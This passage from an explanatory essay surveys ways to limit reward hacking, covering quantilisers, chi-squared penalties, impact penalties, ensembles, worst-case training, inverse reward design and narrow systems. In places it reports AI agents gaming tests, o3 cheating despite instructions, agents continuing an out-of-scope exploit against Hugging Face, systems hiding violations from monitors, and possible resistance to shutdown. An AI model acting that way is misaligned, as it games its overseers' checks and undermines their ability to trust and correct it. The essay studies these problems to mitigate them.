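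Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward never dropped under this early-stopping rule in their simulated environments. However, stopping early sacrificed between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

They could calculate the angle because they had created both reward functions, but a developer would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to assess some of the system's behaviour. With an assumed angle of only 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and the walker would follow the fence south as if there were no rule.

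Khalaf and colleagues propose a similar remedy for best-of-n sampling. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the n at which the average true score peaks. Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile by proxy score, except that answers above the 90th percentile are worthless. The average quality is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

which is about 0.4 for n = 1, peaks at 0.49 for n = 3 and falls to 0.10 for n = 20. The calibration happens only once, so the true scores can come from an expensive source, such as a stronger reward model. The result is only as good as that source.

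### Choosing at random among the better options

Another way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market, which may do so even if it accidentally causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human traders do. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1 per cent if q = 0.01), keeping the actions' relative probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula, including for ties at the threshold.

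If P(x) is an action's probability under the trusted distribution, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most P(x)/q. For any kind of harm that cannot be negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

Suppose one trader's strategy in a million causes a crash that costs $1 billion, and the others do no harm. Copying a random trader has an expected harm of $1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most $100,000, however high the disastrous strategy scores. If that strategy scores highest, a maximiser will choose it every time, with an expected harm of $1 billion.

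Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. For the same bound, the quantiliser scores slightly higher on the proxy. With q = 0.01, its choice is at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But the paper also asks where trusted distributions would come from. If one strategy in a hundred caused a crash, the bound for q = 0.01 would permit a crash every time.

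The bound also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises each of ten steps separately, with q = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but it requires a trusted distribution over plans.

The other objection is that weaker optimisation reduces performance. A quantiliser rarely takes actions that are very unlikely under its trusted distribution, so it tends to miss brilliant actions as well as avoid disastrous ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution.

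One way to limit the damage is myopic training, which limits how far ahead training looks. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests, then writes code, and earns a reward if the code passes. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests, because the reward also reinforces how it wrote them. In myopic training, an overseer approves or rejects the tests when the agent writes them, and the later pass does not reinforce them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues used this method to avoid reward hacking over several steps, including in a case like this one. Myopic training cannot prevent hacking within a single step, and the overseer's approval is itself a proxy.

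### Staying close to a trusted policy

The KL penalty used in chatbot training also keeps a system near a trusted starting point, but it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty that is much harsher on rare, extreme behaviour. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximises

average proxy reward − λ × √χ²

The calculation of χ² (chi-squared) divides how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action by how often the trusted policy does. It then squares this ratio, averages the result over the trusted policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is its correlation with the true reward, so a weaker correlation means a heavier penalty.

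Because χ² squares the probability ratio, the penalty outweighs the gain from the exploit that Kwa and colleagues constructed. In the earlier example, one answer in 100,000 had an error above a million, which raised the average score by 15 while barely increasing the KL divergence. The policy made such answers about nine trillion times as likely as before, so χ² is about 90 million. With σ = 2 and r = 0.5, as in that example, the penalty is about 16,500, compared with the gain of 15.

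Laidlaw's penalty compares the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions. A driver who takes one different turning changes a single action but may spend the rest of the journey on unfamiliar roads.

In theory, this penalty guarantees a minimum change in the true reward compared with the trusted policy. In practice, a second neural network has to estimate the ratios by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, and the resulting policy still entered situations the trusted policy never reached. Training the network for longer made such visits much rarer.

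### Penalising side effects

A designer who cannot list everything a robot might damage can penalise it for changing things in general. Relative reachability, one such impact penalty, counts the states of the world that the robot has made harder to reach. Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and a vase can be whole or broken, which gives 20 states. Breaking the vase puts ten of them, half the total, permanently out of reach. If going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, and the penalty is w times the share of states lost, the robot goes round whenever w is above 4, even if the designer never mentioned the vase.

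Attainable utility preservation uses a set of other goals instead of a count of states. It penalises an action by how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases, so it also discourages a robot from collecting the keys to every room.

Both penalties need a baseline, and the obvious choices can all lead to unwanted behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating their lunch. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, it has a reason to undo its own good work. A robot that earns a reward for putting out a kitchen fire could then relight it, because without the robot the kitchen would have burnt down. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes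 this incentive, but the robot may then leave its own damage unrepaired, since the damage is already part of the baseline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2018 comparison of several impact penalties by Krakovna and colleagues, which used gridworlds, simulated rooms small enough for a program to consider every state. Real environments have far too many states for that. Someone would also have to decide which changes matter, since even moving a speck of dust changes the state of the world.

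Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, a robot can safely maximise an incomplete proxy if it keeps every feature the proxy omits exactly constant and the proxy values the other features correctly given those fixed levels. Any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in true utility. In Neth's example, where happiness and beauty both start at 3, maximising happiness while holding beauty constant raises true utility from 6 to about 6.6, almost the best possible.

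The same rule prevents harm in the recommendation system but does not improve it. Diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 units in the budget. With those fixed, revenue and engagement cannot rise above 1, so true utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect impact penalties to remain difficult to implement because the features to protect are numerous and largely unknown. Neth similarly argues that it is hard to hold something constant without being able to measure it.

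### Using several measures

If one reward model has a flaw, another may not share it. Developers can therefore train several models, called an ensemble, and reward an answer only when the models agree. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 6, 6 and 5, and another answer 12, 5 and 4. The second answer has the higher average, but it probably exploits a flaw in the first model. If developers compare the answers by their lowest scores, they will choose the first. Neth cites Coste and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that ensembles help to reduce overoptimisation.

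An ensemble cannot remove errors that all its members share. Suppose quality and a single model's errors are normally distributed with the same variance, so each extra point of score corresponds to an expected half point of quality. Averaging ten models with independent errors would raise this to 0.91 points. If half of the error variance came from a mistake common to all ten, the figure would be only 0.65, and adding more models could not raise it above two-thirds.

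The models are likely to share errors because they often learn from the same comparisons by the same raters. If the raters prefer flattery, every model will give a flattering answer a high score, so even the lowest score will be high.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes reducing the reward wherever several learned estimates of an action's value disagree, or wherever human annotators do. In tests with gridworlds, simulated robots and simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent less reward hacking than with nine other methods. The method assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever disagreement is small, which is false when the estimates or annotators share the same error.

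Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble for training a chatbot. It improved only slightly on the trusted policy, which is disappointing. Its worst-case result was also poorer than that of their own method, but that comparison favours their method because they had trained it for the worst case.

A hard constraint uses a second measure as a limit instead of adding it to the score. If the recommendation system must keep content diversity at 5 or more, maximising revenue and engagement reduces well-being to zero but leaves diversity at 5. True utility is then about 17.2, compared with 14.1 without any constraint. If well-being also has a minimum of 5, true utility reaches its maximum of 20. The constraints work this well only because the designer has chosen the right levels and can measure both features. Singha points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its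 reward.

### Training for the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues go further than an ensemble by considering every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward. Karwowski's stopping rule uses similar reasoning, but with an angle instead of a correlation.

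To see how this works, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the trusted policy. The true reward is then

r × proxy reward + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nobody knows the remainder, so the method assumes the least favourable one. If a policy raises the average proxy reward by g, its true reward changes by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

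Suppose r = 0.5 and two policies each raise the proxy by one standard deviation. The first has a χ² of 1.2, so it raises the true reward by at least 0.11 standard deviations. The second has a χ² of 1.5 and could lower the true reward by as much as 0.11. The second policy is further from the trusted one, so the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy can fall more.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, among other tasks. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method and remained competitive on the true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Their policies' scores were higher on average than those of Laidlaw's policies and varied less.

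Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This excludes implausible objectives, so the policy can be less cautious. This version also shows which features a policy is most likely to sacrifice, which could help designers correct the proxy. But its advantage shrank when the tests used features missing from the list, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, while the general version was hardly affected.

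The guarantee holds only if the true objective is in the set, so the designer needs a reasonable value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They picked the value with the best worst-case result, while Laidlaw and colleagues had picked theirs by checking the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do. The guarantee also does not cover situations that the trusted policy never encounters.

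### Revising the proxy

All these methods keep the original proxy, but a designer can also treat it as provisional. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Suppose a delivery robot's reward function subtracts 1 point for each step on a road and 2 for each step on grass. It subtracts nothing for flower beds, because the test area had none. A robot that takes the function literally will cross flower beds to avoid losing points. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer would have written the same function whether or not flower beds mattered, so if it is cautious, it avoids them. This works only if the robot can recognise that flower beds are new, and a robot that avoids everything new may be of little use.

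Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a designer who can replace the robot's proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because in the worst case the robot could ruin a feature the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone could react.

A better result follows from assuming that the robot never wastes resources, so it reduces a feature the proxy leaves out only to free resources for raising the proxy. The designer puts the most sensitive features in the proxy, those that add the most true utility per extra unit of resources. For small enough changes, any rise in the proxy then raises true utility. The designer can update the proxy as the sensitivities change, provided that the robot does not change the world faster than people can respond.

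Updating the proxy in rounds leads to the best possible state if the robot holds the features outside the proxy constant. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive features. The recommendation system needs only two rounds to reach that state.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading diversity for revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
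| After trading well-being for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this requires measurements the designers do not have, which is why they needed a proxy. They left out well-being because they could not measure it, yet the second round has to include it. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing how much each feature adds to true utility.

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Amsterdam did roughly this when it stopped its welfare pilot. The strategy cannot guarantee an improvement, because things may get worse from the first step, but it limits the loss.

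Even this can be hard to do. Harm to unmeasured features may go unnoticed or appear years later, and a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. An organisation may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although Neth thinks preventing such resistance is probably easier than constructing an ideal proxy for every situation.

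### Prohibitions instead of targets

Institutions can also forbid particular actions instead of rewarding results. People working to a target gain from every further increase, but they gain nothing by going beyond what a prohibition requires. Prohibitions also leave people free to use their judgement about everything else, which fits the views of critics of single objectives, such as Kloumann and Tygert.

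However, a list of forbidden actions is as likely to be incomplete as a list of valuable features. People and AI systems also break rules when a score gives them a reason to. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in METR's test. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 Korea Times article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, quotes the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and their peers were doing it.

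Prohibitions cannot replace a target in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward. The developer can subtract points for violations, but only for those a monitor detects. The number of detected violations then becomes another proxy, which a system can reduce by hiding what it does. Strict warnings can also backfire, as the research on inoculation prompting found. Prohibitions are probably most useful where someone can enforce them without relying on the system's incentives, for example by denying an agent access to its test files.

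### Narrower systems

Acemoglu proposes changing what companies build. He thinks the main problem is how they train their models, not how advanced the models are. Companies use reinforcement learning to make one general model better at many specific tasks, each scored by its own imperfect metric. Every round of training adjusts the whole model, so learning to score well at coding may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He compares the result to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes.

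He recommends simpler metrics, which he expects to be harder to game. Above all, he recommends limiting each application to one field and carefully calibrating the measures for each task. A model that only does legal work could still exploit a flaw in its legal metric, but this should not affect anything outside that work.

Acemoglu says he only suspects that his diagnosis is right, because the models are so opaque that nobody can be sure. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on learning to cheat gives it some support, although the UK AI Security Institute found much weaker effects when it tried to reproduce the result. Even if his diagnosis is wrong, narrow systems have another advantage, because a system with few powers can do less damage to the things its objective leaves out.

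The case for simpler metrics is weaker. A simple metric usually leaves out more of what people want, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the features left out are the ones that get worse. The score in CoastRunners was very simple, and optimising it still had unintended effects. The research on constraints and ensembles also suggests using more measures rather than fewer.

It is also unclear how much narrowing would change if companies kept the same underlying models. Acemoglu thinks building specialised applications that use part of a general model is more realistic than training a separate model for each field. Such an application limits what the model can do, but any distortion from earlier training would remain.

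Finally, a narrow system can do serious harm if its measure is wrong. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs had one task and one simple measure, yet it was biased against Black patients. Careful calibration, which Acemoglu could say was missing here, would have required a second measure, of how ill the patients were.
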